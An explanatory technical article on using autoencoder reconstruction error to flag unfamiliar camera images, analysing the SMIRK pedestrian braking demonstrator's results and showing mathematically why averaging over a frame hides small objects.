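# Autoencoder reconstruction error as an out-of-distribution detector for camera images, and the curse of dimensionality

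## How an autoencoder is used to flag unfamiliar camera images

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds the input from the compressed form. Engineers often train one on ordinary camera images and use it to flag unfamiliar ones. If it rebuilds a new image badly, they take the image to differ in kind from the training data. Such an image is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or in older statistical terms an outlier or anomaly. An input that belongs to the normal data is an inlier. On road scenes, the method responds well to changes that alter the whole picture, such as nightfall, but poorly to a small strange object on an otherwise normal road. The engineers of one pedestrian braking demonstrator attributed the poor response to small objects to the "curse of dimensionality", the difficulties that come with data of very many dimensions. Whether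 they are right depends on how the method scores an image.

### Why a camera system needs an alarm

A network that recognises objects can only assign them to a fixed list of classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier trained on pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists, which may label a deer as a car with high confidence. Part of the reason is the softmax, the last step of most classifiers, which turns the raw outputs into shares that add up to one and divides them only among the listed classes. Because the softmax uses the exponential function, a modest lead in the raw outputs becomes near-certainty. With two classes, a lead of 3 gives a confidence of 95%. Newer systems still make this kind of error. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang,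 2026) shows a giraffe that a detector labelled as a horse with a confidence of 0.96.

Object detectors, which draw a box around each object before naming it, can also fail by drawing no box at all, leaving the rest of the vehicle with nothing to act on. Their training treats everything without a label as background, so they learn to ignore unknown objects. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In one road benchmark, a detector trained only on the usual street classes found 142 of 557 unknown obstacles, about a quarter, even though a box with any label counted as a find.

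A safety monitor is a separate component that watches the perception network during operation and can trigger a safe reaction. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys these monitors. Some read the network's internal values, while others, including autoencoders, look only at its input. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) uses an autoencoder because it requires no change to the driving network and works with any architecture. However, an autoencoder measures how unfamiliar an input is, not whether the network makes an error on it. Ferreira and colleagues stress this difference because some unfamiliar inputs are harmless, and a network can also go wrong on familiar ones.

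### From image to score

An image can be written as a list x of D numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The simulated camera in the braking demonstrator of *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) produces colour frames of 752 by 480 pixels, so D = 752 × 480 × 3 = 1,082,880.

The encoder f maps these D numbers to a much shorter list z = f(x), called the code. The space of all possible codes is the latent space, and its number of dimensions is the width of the bottleneck. The decoder g maps the code back to D numbers, x̂ = g(z), which form the rebuilt image. *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability* (An and Cho, 2015) describes the simplest version, in which each half is a single layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Deeper versions stack several layers. Versions for camera images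 usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image.

Training starts from arbitrary weights. The network rebuilds a batch of normal images, and the training program measures the difference between originals and copies, then shifts all the weights slightly to reduce it. This repeats until the error stops falling. The bottleneck matters because a network with a code as long as its input could simply learn to copy that input. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) gives a small example with 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network passes the 784 pixel values through layers of 50 units and learns from 30,000 images. Fifty numbers cannot hold an arbitrary picture of 784 pixels, so the network can make good copies only by using what the digits have in common, such as their empty margins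 and similar stroke thickness.

This procedure is usually called "unsupervised" because the training uses no labelled outliers. Some authors, including An and Cho, call training on clean normal data "semi-supervised", because someone must first have made sure that the data are normal.

After training the weights stay fixed, and each new image receives a score, the mean squared error between the image and its copy:

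s(x) = (1/D) Σ (x_j − x̂_j)², summed over j = 1, …, D

The score is the average squared error over all pixels, so it doesn't show where the errors are. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 at every pixel gives a score of 0.01, and so does an error of 1 at every hundredth pixel with no error elsewhere.

### Setting the threshold

An engineer sets a threshold θ and treats every image with s(x) > θ as an outlier. Outliers are assumed to be unavailable in advance, so θ normally comes from the errors on normal images. Japkowicz and colleagues, whose early work Rausch and colleagues review, derived it from the largest error on any training image, so one odd image can raise the threshold. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, replaced the maximum with a high percentile of the training errors. Rausch and colleagues used the 99th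 percentile when they reproduced that detector, which leaves 1% of the training images above the threshold. Errors also tend to be lower on training images than on new images of the same kind, so a separate set of normal images gives a more realistic threshold.

Stocco and Calzana set the threshold according to the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept. They fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for quantities that are always positive, to the errors on frames from normal driving. The threshold is the error that only the accepted share of normal frames should exceed. For one of their autoencoders, the fitted curve had a shape parameter of 15, which puts the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate at about 1.7 times the average error on normal frames.

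At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a camera that delivers ten frames a second would produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Stocco and Calzana therefore average the error over several consecutive frames before comparing it with θ. A stricter threshold also reduces the number of detections. In their driving simulator, one autoencoder predicted 76% of one driving network's crashes and road departures at a target false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 55% at 1%.

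Some thresholds are set using outliers as well as normal data. The braking demonstrator uses a threshold that rejected roughly as many images as there were outliers in its validation set, so choosing it required a collection of known outliers.

### The working assumption and its origin

This method assumes that the network reconstructs unfamiliar inputs less accurately than familiar ones. The usual argument for this is geometric. Among all possible images, normal ones occupy something like a thin curved surface, called a manifold, and training makes the autoencoder accurate on that surface. If an outlier lies away from the surface, the decoder still returns an image on or near it, and the difference between the outlier and that image is the reconstruction error. *Anomaly scores for generative models* (2019) gives this justification and treats the idea that outliers lie away from the surface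 as a further assumption, separate from anything the network has learned.

*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) points out that training minimises the error on normal data but does not constrain it anywhere else, so some outliers can also be reconstructed well. This has been proved for certain autoencoders. In an experiment by Rausch and colleagues, a digit detector flagged all of 100 letter images as novel. But when they trained a new network without the digits 2, 3 and 5 and tested it on those digits, it accepted 83% of them as known. Handwritten digits are very different from road scenes, but the result suggests that the score depends much more on how different an input looks than on whether its class is new. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a comparison of detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, warns against treating the reconstruction error as a calibrated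 probability that an input is abnormal.

Sources differ on where the idea came from. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* credits An and Cho with proposing the use of reconstruction error, but An and Cho describe that score as existing practice and argue for replacing it. They use a variational autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder output probability distributions instead of single values, and score an image by its probability under the decoder's output distribution. They object that no objective rule sets a threshold for the plain error, whereas a probability of 1% means the same for any data. Rausch and colleagues trace the basic principle to a 1995 publication by Japkowicz and colleagues. *A Vision Inspired Neural Network for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Unordered Data* (2022) instead names the replicator neural network, which borrowed from image compression, as the first autoencoder built specifically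 for the purpose.

Richter and Roy applied the method to robot navigation. Their robot steered with a learned network when an autoencoder classified the camera image as familiar, and switched to a cautious standard behaviour when it did not. In familiar surroundings, the robot drove 50% faster than it could have with the cautious behaviour alone. A false alarm slowed the robot somewhat, which is less serious than a car failing to brake.

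### Two kinds of anomaly and three ways to score them

Road cameras capture at least two kinds of unfamiliar input. A scene-wide change alters most of the frame, as when a car whose training images all come from clear days drives at night. An object anomaly is an unfamiliar object that covers a small part of an otherwise normal frame, such as a dog crossing a road in daylight when the training data contained no dogs. Ferreira and colleagues make a similar distinction between changes of external conditions, such as snow, fog and night, where the content of the scene keeps its meaning, and novelty, such as the dog, where none of the listed classes would be correct. For an autoencoder, the more important difference is how much of the frame changes. A dog that measures 60 by 40 pixels covers less than 1% of a 752 by 480 frame.

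Engineers can apply the same squared errors in different ways:

- The whole-image score is s(x) for the entire camera frame, a single number per image.
- The crop score is s(x) for a cut-out around a detected object, which the autoencoder receives in place of the full frame.
- The error map keeps the squared error of each pixel separately, before any averaging, and so preserves the location of a bad copy.

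A crop score requires a box that defines the crop. If an object detector supplies the box, the score has the blind spot that Ilyas and colleagues describe, because an object the detector misses never reaches the autoencoder. The whole-image score and the error map do not depend on a box.

### Measuring how well a score separates

Two metrics often appear in reports of such detectors. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen inlier, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The FPR95 (false positive rate at 95%) is the share of inliers that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the outliers, so a lower value is better.

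Suppose five normal images have scores of 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 thousandths, and four outliers have scores of 14, 25, 40 and 60. The outlier at 14 scores higher than two of the normal images, the one at 25 scores higher than four, and the other two score higher than all five. The outlier therefore has the higher score in 16 of the 20 possible pairs of an outlier and a normal image, and the AUROC is 0.80. With only four outliers, catching 95% means catching all of them, so the threshold must be below 14. Three of the five normal images score above it, so the FPR95 is 60%. Because the autoencoder reconstructs one outlier well, the detector is useless to anyone who needs to catch nearly every outlier, despite its respectable AUROC.

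FPR95 also has a second definition. Lee and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of the inliers pass, and report the share of outliers that also pass. In the example, all five normal images must pass, which puts the threshold at 30. Two of the four outliers fall below it, so FPR95 is 50% instead of 60%. Values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

Both measures require every test item to be either an inlier or an outlier. This works for whole frames and crops, but not for testing whether a detector finds each strange object in a street that also contains ordinary cars and pedestrians, so Ilyas and colleagues left both measures out of their evaluation.

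## A pedestrian braking system that tried whole frames and then crops

SMIRK is the pedestrian braking demonstrator whose engineers blamed the curse of dimensionality. They tried an autoencoder first on whole camera frames and then on crops. The system came out of a Swedish research project that ran from April 2020 to March 2022. According to *SMILE III Safety analysis and verification/validation of MachIne LEarning based systems*, the funding agency Vinnova's page on the project, one aim was to develop a "safety cage" that handles unreliable input to a perception system. SMIRK runs only in the driving simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC. RISE, the research institute that publishes its code, warns against using it in a real vehicle.

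### A veto on emergency braking

SMIRK operates in very simple conditions: a single-lane country road with green fields, clear daylight, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A radar detects objects ahead. When it predicts a collision within four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera frame to YOLOv5s, a small, fast object detector trained to find only pedestrians. If YOLOv5s finds one, the autoencoder checks whether the detection resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check that it is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes these checks, and always at full force.

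The autoencoder therefore works as a veto on braking, meant to prevent "ghost braking", an emergency stop for something that is not a pedestrian. The engineers considered this hazard especially hard to control, because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system missed but cannot counteract an emergency stop. A false alarm from the autoencoder is more dangerous here than in Richter and Roy's robot, because it cancels the braking for a real person. Since only one object appears in each scenario, the engineers decided that an object rejected once stays rejected in all later frames.

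Five simple shapes serve as the unfamiliar objects: spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. For *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the engineers recorded 20 scenarios with each shape and 616 with each of eight simulated pedestrians, always from a stationary car. They then divided the figures and shapes among three datasets:

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | cylinder |
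| Internal test | woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | sphere, cone |
| Verification | woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | cube, pyramid |

No figure or shape appears in more than one dataset, so in both tests the autoencoder has to accept new people and reject new shapes. This is harder than recognising the three figures it was trained on.

### From the whole frame to the crop

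The engineers first gave the autoencoder the entire camera frame. This showed promise for detecting major changes in the surroundings, such as nightfall or heavy fog. But the reconstruction error differed too little between frames with a pedestrian and frames with a shape, so they soon gave up on using whole frames to reject shapes.

They regarded this as consistent with the general effect of the curse of dimensionality on anomaly detection, and cited a 2012 survey by Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel. In the same sentence they wrote that the anomalies were "dwarfed by the background information", which is a different explanation. A background can dwarf an object because both contribute to the same average, which is called dilution. Dilution would also occur in a small image if the object covered the same fraction of it.

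The engineers then switched to a crop score, using the boxes from YOLOv5s. They tried three ways of turning a box into an input of fixed shape:

- They cut out a square centred on the middle pixel of the box.
- They cut out the whole box and padded it with grey pixels until it was square.
- They stretched the contents of the box to fill a rectangle with the average proportions of a pedestrian in the development data.

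Stretching worked best, and SMIRK uses it. The engineers published no figures for this comparison, but the shape of a pedestrian's box may explain the result. A box might be 20 pixels wide and 60 high. Padding it to a 60-by-60 square makes two thirds of the input plain grey, which an autoencoder copies almost perfectly, and this brings back some of the dilution that the crop was meant to remove. A square around the middle pixel either cuts off the head and feet or includes road and grass on both sides. Stretching fills the whole input with the contents of the box. It also distorts any object whose proportions differ from a pedestrian's, which may help or hinder the detection of a sphere or cube.

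The crop depends on the object detector, but this matters less here than in a general alarm for unknown objects. If YOLOv5s misses a cone, SMIRK correctly does not brake for it. The autoencoder only has to handle shapes that YOLOv5s has mistaken for people. The engineers expect future systems to combine different selections of the image. A whole-frame score could then detect night and fog while a crop score checks individual objects.

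### The bottleneck and the threshold

SMIRK's autoencoder comes from Alibi Detect, an open-source library. Its encoder has three convolutional layers followed by a dense layer, in which every output depends on every input, and it produces a code of 1,024 numbers. The engineers chose this width to limit graphics processor memory use, not as the result of a search for the width that best separates people from shapes.

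They state that the bottleneck compresses the input by 96.66%, so the code is about one thirtieth as long as the input. This implies an input of roughly 30,700 numbers, or 10,200 colour pixels. A full camera frame has about 35 times as many pixels.

The threshold is 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a typical error of about 6% of the brightness range. The engineers chose the threshold so that the autoencoder would reject as many images as there were known outliers. The rejected images are not necessarily those outliers, and for every outlier that stays below the threshold, one pedestrian image ends up above it.

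The only outliers available for setting the threshold were cylinders, which appear in 0.23% of the development images. If they are equally common among the 27,843 validation images, about 64 outlier images were used to set it. SMIRK's detector therefore does not fully test whether normal data alone are enough, although the shapes in the two test sets were new to it.

### Fewer false detections, more missed pedestrians

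The engineers counted a detection as correct if the predicted box and the true box overlapped sufficiently, meaning that the area they share was at least half of the area they cover together. Any other box was a false positive. This category includes boxes around shapes, but also badly placed boxes around real people. A pedestrian without any accepted box was a miss. Within 80 metres of the car, adding the autoencoder changed the counts as follows:

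| Dataset | Images | False positives, YOLOv5s alone | False positives, with autoencoder | Misses, YOLOv5s alone | Misses, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 105,588 | 444 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Verification | 158,066 | 330 | 23 | 210 | 2,972 |

The engineers had added the autoencoder to reject shapes that YOLOv5s mistook for pedestrians, and it rejected all of them. The remaining false positives were badly placed boxes around people. SMIRK's requirements allow false positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres. YOLOv5s alone exceeded this limit on both datasets, with rates of 0.42% and 0.21%. Adding the autoencoder reduced them to 0.012% and 0.015%.

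On the internal test data, the autoencoder removed 431 false positives and 20 correct pedestrian detections. On the verification data, it removed 307 false positives and 2,762 correct detections, or about nine correct detections for every false positive. This is partly because pedestrians appear in 97% of the images, so rejecting even a small share of the correct detections removes many of them. The 2,762 lost detections are only 1.8% of the correct ones within 80 metres.

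SMIRK still met its limit for misses, which is 7% of images within 50 metres. The rate on the verification data rose from 0.18% to 3.2%. (One table gives 2,972 misses for this range, the same number as for 80 metres, but 2,927 agrees with the other tables.)

Another requirement limits repeated misses, which matter more to a braking system than a single lost frame. A sequence of five consecutive images counts as a repeated miss if the system misses a pedestrian at least twice. Adding the autoencoder raised the share of such sequences in the verification data from 0.13% to 2.3%. The engineers counted this as a pass because their results tables apply a limit of 3%. But under their list of requirements, 99% of sequences must be free of repeated misses, so the system with the autoencoder fails.

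### Who was rejected

The engineers also broke the verification results down by type of pedestrian. They did not comment on how unevenly the new misses were distributed, but subtracting the correct detections with the autoencoder from those without it shows a clear pattern:

| Figure | Correct detections, YOLOv5s alone | Rejected by the autoencoder | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,495 | 13 | 0.02% |
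| Child | 63,408 | 203 | 0.3% |
| Male construction worker | 67,555 | 2,546 | 3.8% |

The construction worker is the only adult man in the verification data, so all 2,546 losses among men, 92% of the total, are his. The autoencoder plausibly flagged him as an outlier because his clothing was unfamiliar. The woman was equally new to the autoencoder, but the development data already contained business clothes like hers. With only one worker in the data, the effect of his clothes cannot be separated from that of his build or posture.

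All the lost detections were of pedestrians less than 50 metres from the car. The autoencoder rejected roughly 9% of the correct detections of the worker in that range, if the three figures appear there about equally often. At 50 to 80 metres, it rejected none of the 65,285 correctly detected pedestrians.

Clothing was probably not the only cause. On the internal test data, where the clothes were closer to those in training, all 21 newly lost detections showed running people, and 16 showed people partly outside the frame. On the verification data, the autoencoder rejected 7% of correctly detected people at the edge of the frame. People cut off by the frame look different from most of the crops the autoencoder learned to reconstruct.

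The effect of these rejections on the road depends on when SMIRK makes its decision. At its top speed of 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, so if a pedestrian is already standing in its path, the first check falls in the range where the autoencoder rejected nobody. The first check falls within 50 metres if the car is travelling below 45 km/h or if someone steps onto the road late. Because a rejection is permanent, a single mistaken one at that moment means SMIRK never brakes for the person.

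The tests of the complete system did not reveal this problem. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity every time. It avoided all but two collisions, both with people who had started no more than 20 metres from the car. It also never braked for a shape. Only four of the 25 encounters involved the construction worker, and the engineers repeated each with slightly altered distances and speeds, which made eight runs with the worker. A failure that affects about one close image in eleven could easily go unnoticed in eight runs.

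### Failure at close range

While developing SMIRK, the engineers noticed that the autoencoder was unreliable for objects near the car. They plotted the reconstruction errors on the validation images for all distances, and then only for objects more than 10, 20 and 30 metres away. With all distances included, the errors of cylinders and pedestrians overlapped, and objects of different kinds rose above the threshold. Beyond 30 metres, the threshold separated cylinders from pedestrians well.

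A minimum distance of 30 metres would have made the veto more accurate, but would also have switched it off for many objects. The engineers settled on 10 metres, so the autoencoder does not check detections closer than that. This rule seems to have removed only part of the problem, since every new miss on the verification data occurred within 50 metres.

The engineers attributed the failure to limited training data, because the vast majority of their images show pedestrians farther away. Another possible cause is the amount of visible detail. A distant pedestrian covers few pixels, and stretching them produces a blurred crop that is easy to reconstruct. A nearby pedestrian shows folds of clothing and facial features, which a code of 1,024 numbers may not preserve. More training images would help with the first cause but might do little about the second. Cropping removes error caused by the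 background, but neither of these causes involves the background, so the score is still not a reliable measure of how unfamiliar an object is.

### Limits of the comparison

The engineers published no reconstruction errors or detection rates for the whole-frame version, and they did not state its bottleneck width or whether they downscaled the frames first. The "too small" difference could mean that the scores for pedestrians and shapes overlapped completely, or that there was a consistent gap too narrow for a dependable threshold. These cases call for different remedies, because a consistent gap would show that the information had survived the averaging. The engineers also gave no numbers for the success with night and fog.

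Apart from moving clouds, hardly anything in the scenes changes unless a script changes it. This should also make the background easy to learn and keep its error low, so the failure with small shapes could well be worse on real roads, where trees, buildings and shadows vary from frame to frame. Scene-wide changes such as night and fog, however, are easier to detect here than on real roads, because the training images all show the same sunny road. Detecting them may not even require an autoencoder. The engineers already compare the colours of new images with those of the existing data, and they point out that night images would have a substantially different colour distribution.

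In the doctoral thesis *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, Henriksson (2023), the engineer who designed SMIRK's outlier detection, recommends testing such detectors in more real-world scenarios. RISE also coordinates a successor project, SMILE IV, which applies the safety architecture to small autonomous vehicles.

Even within the simulator, the move from frames to crops does not isolate the effect of dimensionality. It reduced the number of input values, but it also removed most of the background from the average error. It changed what the autoencoder learns from its training data, from what this road looks like to what a pedestrian looks like, which is much closer to what SMIRK needs to check. It also made the compression milder, since a code of 1,024 numbers is one thirtieth the length of the crop but would be less than a thousandth the length of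 a full-resolution frame. Any of these changes could have improved the rejection of shapes.

The engineers could have separated some of these explanations by keeping the whole-frame autoencoder and averaging its error map only inside the box around the detected object, but they report no such test. The network, its training data and its bottleneck would have stayed the same, and only the background would have dropped out of the score. If the shapes had then stood out, the problem would have been averaging the error over the whole frame.

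## Why averaging over the frame hides a small object

The whole-image score averages the error over every pixel in the frame, so a small object adds little to it. In *An Encoder-Decoder Based Approach for Anomaly Detection with Application in Additive Manufacturing*, Jin, Tan and colleagues (2019) write that if only a small area looks abnormal in infrared images of a laser fusing plastic powder, the evidence may be "buried in noise and averaged out". The object becomes hard to detect only if the scores of normal frames differ from one another by more than the object adds. Otherwise, an engineer can lower the threshold to detect it.

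### What the object adds to the score

Take a frame of D pixels, each with a single squared error averaged over its three colour channels. For SMIRK's camera, D is then 752 × 480 = 360,960. An object covers k of these pixels, a fraction f = k/D of the frame, and raises the average error in that area by Δ. The whole-image score rises by

fΔ = kΔ/D

The factor f is the dilution, and Δ is the object's error minus the error of whatever the normal frames show in the same place. Nearly all of SMIRK's frames show a pedestrian there, so Δ may be much smaller than it would be if they showed empty road.

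Let B be the standard deviation of the whole-image score among normal frames. The object then stands out by

d = fΔ/B

standard deviations. If the scores of frames with and without the object follow normal distributions with the same spread, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A separation of one standard deviation gives an AUROC of 0.76, and a separation of three gives 0.98.

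### How much the background score varies

The background error changes from frame to frame, mainly because some scenes contain more fine detail than others. Averaging over the frame reduces this variation less when the errors of different pixels rise and fall together.

Suppose the error at each pixel has a standard deviation of σ across frames, and the correlation between two pixels' errors is ρ on average. The variance of the sum of all D errors is the total of a table with D rows and D columns, which holds the covariance of every pair of pixels. The D entries on the diagonal are each σ², and the other D(D − 1) entries average ρσ². Dividing the total by D² gives the variance of the average:

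B² = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/D]

*Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) contains a short proof of this formula for equally correlated measurements. The formula also holds for unequal correlations if ρ is their average over all pairs (*Hear Both Sides*, 2026).

The term (1 − ρ)/D shrinks as the number of pixels grows, but ρ does not. This leads to two different scaling rules:

- With independent errors, ρ = 0 and B = σ/√D. The separation is d = (Δ/σ) × k/√D.
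- Once correlation dominates, B is close to σ√ρ. The separation is d = Δ/(σ√ρ) × k/D.

The two terms are equal when ρ is about 1/D, which is roughly three in a million for this frame. In real frames ρ is almost certainly far higher, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same patch of grass, foliage or asphalt.

In these formulas, doubling the camera's resolution in both directions multiplies k and D by four. The separation then doubles if the errors are independent and stays the same if their average correlation is fixed, so the extra pixels don't make the object harder to find.

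### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. An object of 4,000 pixels covers 1.1% of a 752 by 480 frame and raises the error at those pixels by Δ = 0.010. The error at each pixel varies by σ = 0.004 between frames. The same object fills 70% of the crop in the last row.

| Score | Rise caused by the object | Standard deviation of normal scores | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
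| Whole frame, independent errors | 0.00011 | 0.0000067 | 17 | above 0.999 |
| Whole frame, correlated errors | 0.00011 | 0.0003 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Crop | 0.0070 | 0.0015 | 4.7 | above 0.999 |

If the pixel errors are independent, their random variations cancel almost completely when averaged over 360,960 pixels. Averaging reduces the object's error to about a ninetieth of its size, but it reduces the noise by a factor of 600, so a rise of about one ten-thousandth in the average is 17 standard deviations.

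Correlated errors do not cancel in this way. An average correlation of only about 0.006 raises the standard deviation to 0.0003, and the detector then does little better than chance. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the objects would also flag 90% of the normal frames.

Small patches of correlated error are enough to produce an average correlation of 0.006. If the errors rise and fall together within patches of 45 by 45 pixels, while different patches vary independently, the average correlation is about 0.006 and the frame behaves as though it had 178 independent parts instead of 360,960. A bush or a stretch of gravel can easily be as large as one of these patches.

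Cropping makes the object's contribution to the score 63 times as large. The crop's score also varies more because it averages over fewer pixels, and the example assumes its standard deviation is five times that of the full-frame score. Relative to the standard deviation, the object's contribution is therefore about 13 times as large.

If the errors were independent, an object with the same Δ would need to cover about 720 pixels, a square 27 pixels wide, to stand out by three standard deviations in the whole-frame average. With the correlated errors, it would need to cover about 32,500 pixels, a square 180 pixels wide, which is 9% of the frame.

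Background error hides the object because it varies from frame to frame and does not average out. A large number of pixels does not hide the object by itself, since the frame has the same number in both cases.

Independent noise can still hide a very small object. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (2010) gives the statistical counterpart of the k/√D rule. If m of p measurements contain a signal of size A, a test that adds up the squares of all p measurements becomes powerless when mA²/√p approaches zero. In simulations in *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015), a test of this kind was essentially powerless when only about six of 10,000 counts were raised. Six is far below the square root of 10,000, which is 100, whereas the example object's 4,000 pixels are well above the square root of 360,960, about 600.

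### Correcting for the background, and why a sum does not help

If background errors rise and fall together, the errors in one part of the frame can be used to estimate those in the rest. *Visual Anomaly Detection Via Partition Memory Bank Module and Error Estimation* (2022) uses this to reduce false detections caused by many small errors in normal regions. The method estimates each image's background error by averaging a fixed percentage of the smallest errors, subtracts that estimate from the error map, and adds up what is left.

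In the worked example, a correction that removed nine tenths of the background variation would raise the separation from 0.37 to 3.7, even though the score would still cover the whole frame. But the improvement depends on how well the pixels with the smallest errors represent the others. In a road scene, those pixels may lie in the sky or on smooth asphalt, and their errors may be a poor guide to the error in a hedge.

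The benefit of this method comes from the subtraction rather than the sum. For frames of fixed size, the sum is D times the average, so it ranks all frames in the same order and gives the same AUROC, with a threshold D times as high. In the example, the object adds 40 to the summed error instead of 0.00011 to the average, but the standard deviation of the background grows by the same factor, from 0.0003 to 108, so the ratio between them is still 0.37.

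Taking the square root of the sum, which gives the ordinary distance between the original and the copy, also leaves the order unchanged. The sum behaves differently from the average only if the inputs vary in size, because large crops then get higher scores than small ones. SMIRK avoids this by stretching every crop to the same dimensions.

*Anomaly Detection via Reverse Distillation from One-Class Embedding* (2022) describes averaging as unfair to images with small anomalous regions, so it scores each image by the highest value in its anomaly map. But *Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders* (2026), a paper on medical images, still scores each image by the mean of its error map.

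### A measurement with wildlife cameras

SMIRK's engineers did not test how much of their problem came from averaging, but de la Rosa, Rivera and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in *PARDINUS*, using wildlife cameras in Spanish nature parks. Motion sensors trigger these cameras, and 37,503 of the 45,728 pictures in the dataset show no animal.

The researchers trained autoencoders only on empty pictures, so every animal counted as an anomaly. They expected small animals to escape detection, because the autoencoder copies the rest of the picture well, which keeps the average error low. They therefore compared errors averaged over the whole picture with errors averaged within each of 24 blocks, in a grid six wide and four high. In both versions, a classifier trained on labelled pictures used the errors to decide whether a picture contained an anomaly.

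| Classifier | Errors averaged over | AUROC | Animals missed | Empty pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | whole picture | 0.830 | 18.6% | 30.9% |
| Small neural network | 24 blocks | 0.922 | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| Random forest | whole picture | 0.932 | 6.9% | 18.9% |
| Random forest | 24 blocks | 0.968 | 3.0% | 14.2% |

With a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, using blocks reduced the share of missed animals by more than half. Doubling the number of blocks from 24 did not improve AUROC further, so 24 were enough for these pictures.

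The pictures and the design of the autoencoders stayed the same, so this is fairly direct evidence of dilution. But the blocks also gave the classifier information about where the errors were, and some of the gain may come from that. Whole pictures still gave an AUROC of 0.932, so dilution weakened the signal but did not remove it, at least for a classifier that combined three measures of error and was trained on labelled examples of animals. An alarm for unknown objects on a road has no such examples to train on.

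De la Rosa and colleagues also observed that background error varied between pictures, which is what makes dilution harmful. At night, the flash lit only part of the scene and left about half the picture black, so the autoencoder copied night pictures accurately with or without an animal. It copied dense vegetation poorly even when no animal was present. A night picture with an animal could therefore have a lower error than an empty picture of shrubs. The researchers sorted the pictures into seven groups of similar appearance, trained an autoencoder for each, and gave the classifier the group as well as the errors. The classifier could then treat an error as high for a night picture even if it would have been ordinary for a picture of shrubs.

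### The same dilution during training

The calculations so far assumed a value for Δ, but Δ depends on what the autoencoder learns to reconstruct. Training minimizes the same average over the frame, so a small object also has little influence on what the network learns.

Suppose a pedestrian like those in the training images covers 1.1% of the frame and differs from the road by 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the autoencoder draws road in the pedestrian's place, the squared error there is 0.2² = 0.04, but the average over the frame rises by only 0.00044. If the background error averages 0.004, making the background 11% more accurate would lower the training loss by as much as drawing the pedestrian perfectly. At twice the distance, the same pedestrian would cover a quarter of the area, and a background improvement of less than 3% would be enough.

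*Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) describes the penalty for neglecting a small but important part of an image as "almost negligible". In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the gradient, the signal that determines how training changes the weights. The gradient's strength depends on how many pixels something covers, which biases the encoder towards whatever fills most of the frame.

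This matters most when the bottleneck is narrow, because the background and the object must share the limited space in the code. The trade-off is easy to calculate for a linear autoencoder. Bouman and Heskes (2025) recall in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that training makes such a network keep the directions in which the training images vary most, with the variation summed over all pixels.

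If the pedestrian appears equally often at each of 90 positions that tile the frame, the variation at each position totals 4,000 × 0.04/90, or about 1.8. A change in overall brightness with a standard deviation of 0.01 totals 360,960 × 0.0001, or about 36. A linear autoencoder would therefore keep the brightness change first, and would need another 89 numbers in its code to reproduce the pedestrian in every position. It would also keep any other pattern of variation across the whole frame before the pedestrian if that pattern's standard deviation exceeded about 0.2% of the brightness range. Nonlinear networks can store a position in far fewer numbers, so they need not do this badly, but their training loss weights the pixels in the same way.

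Squared error also penalises a pedestrian drawn in the wrong place. *Improving Image Autoencoder Embeddings with Perceptual Loss* (2020) gives the example of a striped image, where a copy with the stripes shifted by one pixel has a higher error than a copy in one uniform colour. Likewise, an autoencoder that draws a pedestrian beside the true position adds error both where the pedestrian is missing and where the copy appears. Drawing a figure of uniform colour reduces the error only if the copy overlaps the original by more than half. Until the network can locate small figures fairly precisely, it gets a lower loss by leaving them out.

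### Pedestrians that disappear from the copy

Seck, Dahmane and colleagues (2018), in *Baselines and a datasheet for the Cerema AWP dataset*, found this kind of erasure with pedestrians. They trained a convolutional autoencoder on whole images, reduced to 256 by 158 pixels, of five people walking through a test tunnel. The images cover ten combinations of lighting and weather, including artificial rain and fog, and the scene is otherwise always the same. The autoencoder reproduced the tunnel and the weather easily, but the researchers could not get it to reproduce the pedestrians, even though they appeared throughout the training images.

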